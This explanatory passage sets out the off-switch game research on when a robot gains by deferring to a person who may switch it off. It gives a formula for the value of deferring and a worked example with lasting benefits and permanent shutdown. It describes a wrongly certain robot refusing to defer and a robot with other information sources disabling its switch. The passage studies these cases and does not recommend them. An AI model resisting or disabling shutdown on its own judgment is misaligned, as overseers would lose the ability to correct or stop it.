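A robot that is certain of an action's utility, U, gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and it loses by deferring to anyone who might be wrong. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain behaves the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that nature draws U from a distribution both players know. If the robot's beliefs instead rule out a harmful outcome that is possible, it assigns no value to letting the person decide.

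Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is how much the chance of permission rises, on average, when U rises by one unit. C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the person's decision, and the second is the expected loss if the person overruled the robot at random. The first term is larger when there is more uncertainty and smaller when the person responds only weakly to U.

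A designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most valuable to people when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more about U and then decide for itself. Thornley and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the robot must already want what is best for the person, and that giving an AI system this goal is much of what makes alignment hard.

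Each game has only one decision, and longer interactions are left to later work. A simple extension shows that the conflict can return when an action's benefits last. Suppose a good action gives the person 10 at every step from now on, which is worth 1,000 at γ = 0.99, while a bad one still causes a single loss of 20. If the action has an 80 per cent chance of being good and shutdown is permanent, a mistaken shutdown loses so much that the robot defers only if the person errs less than 0.5 per cent of the time. If people could notice the mistake and switch the robot back on after ten steps, it would defer at error rates of up to about 5 per cent.
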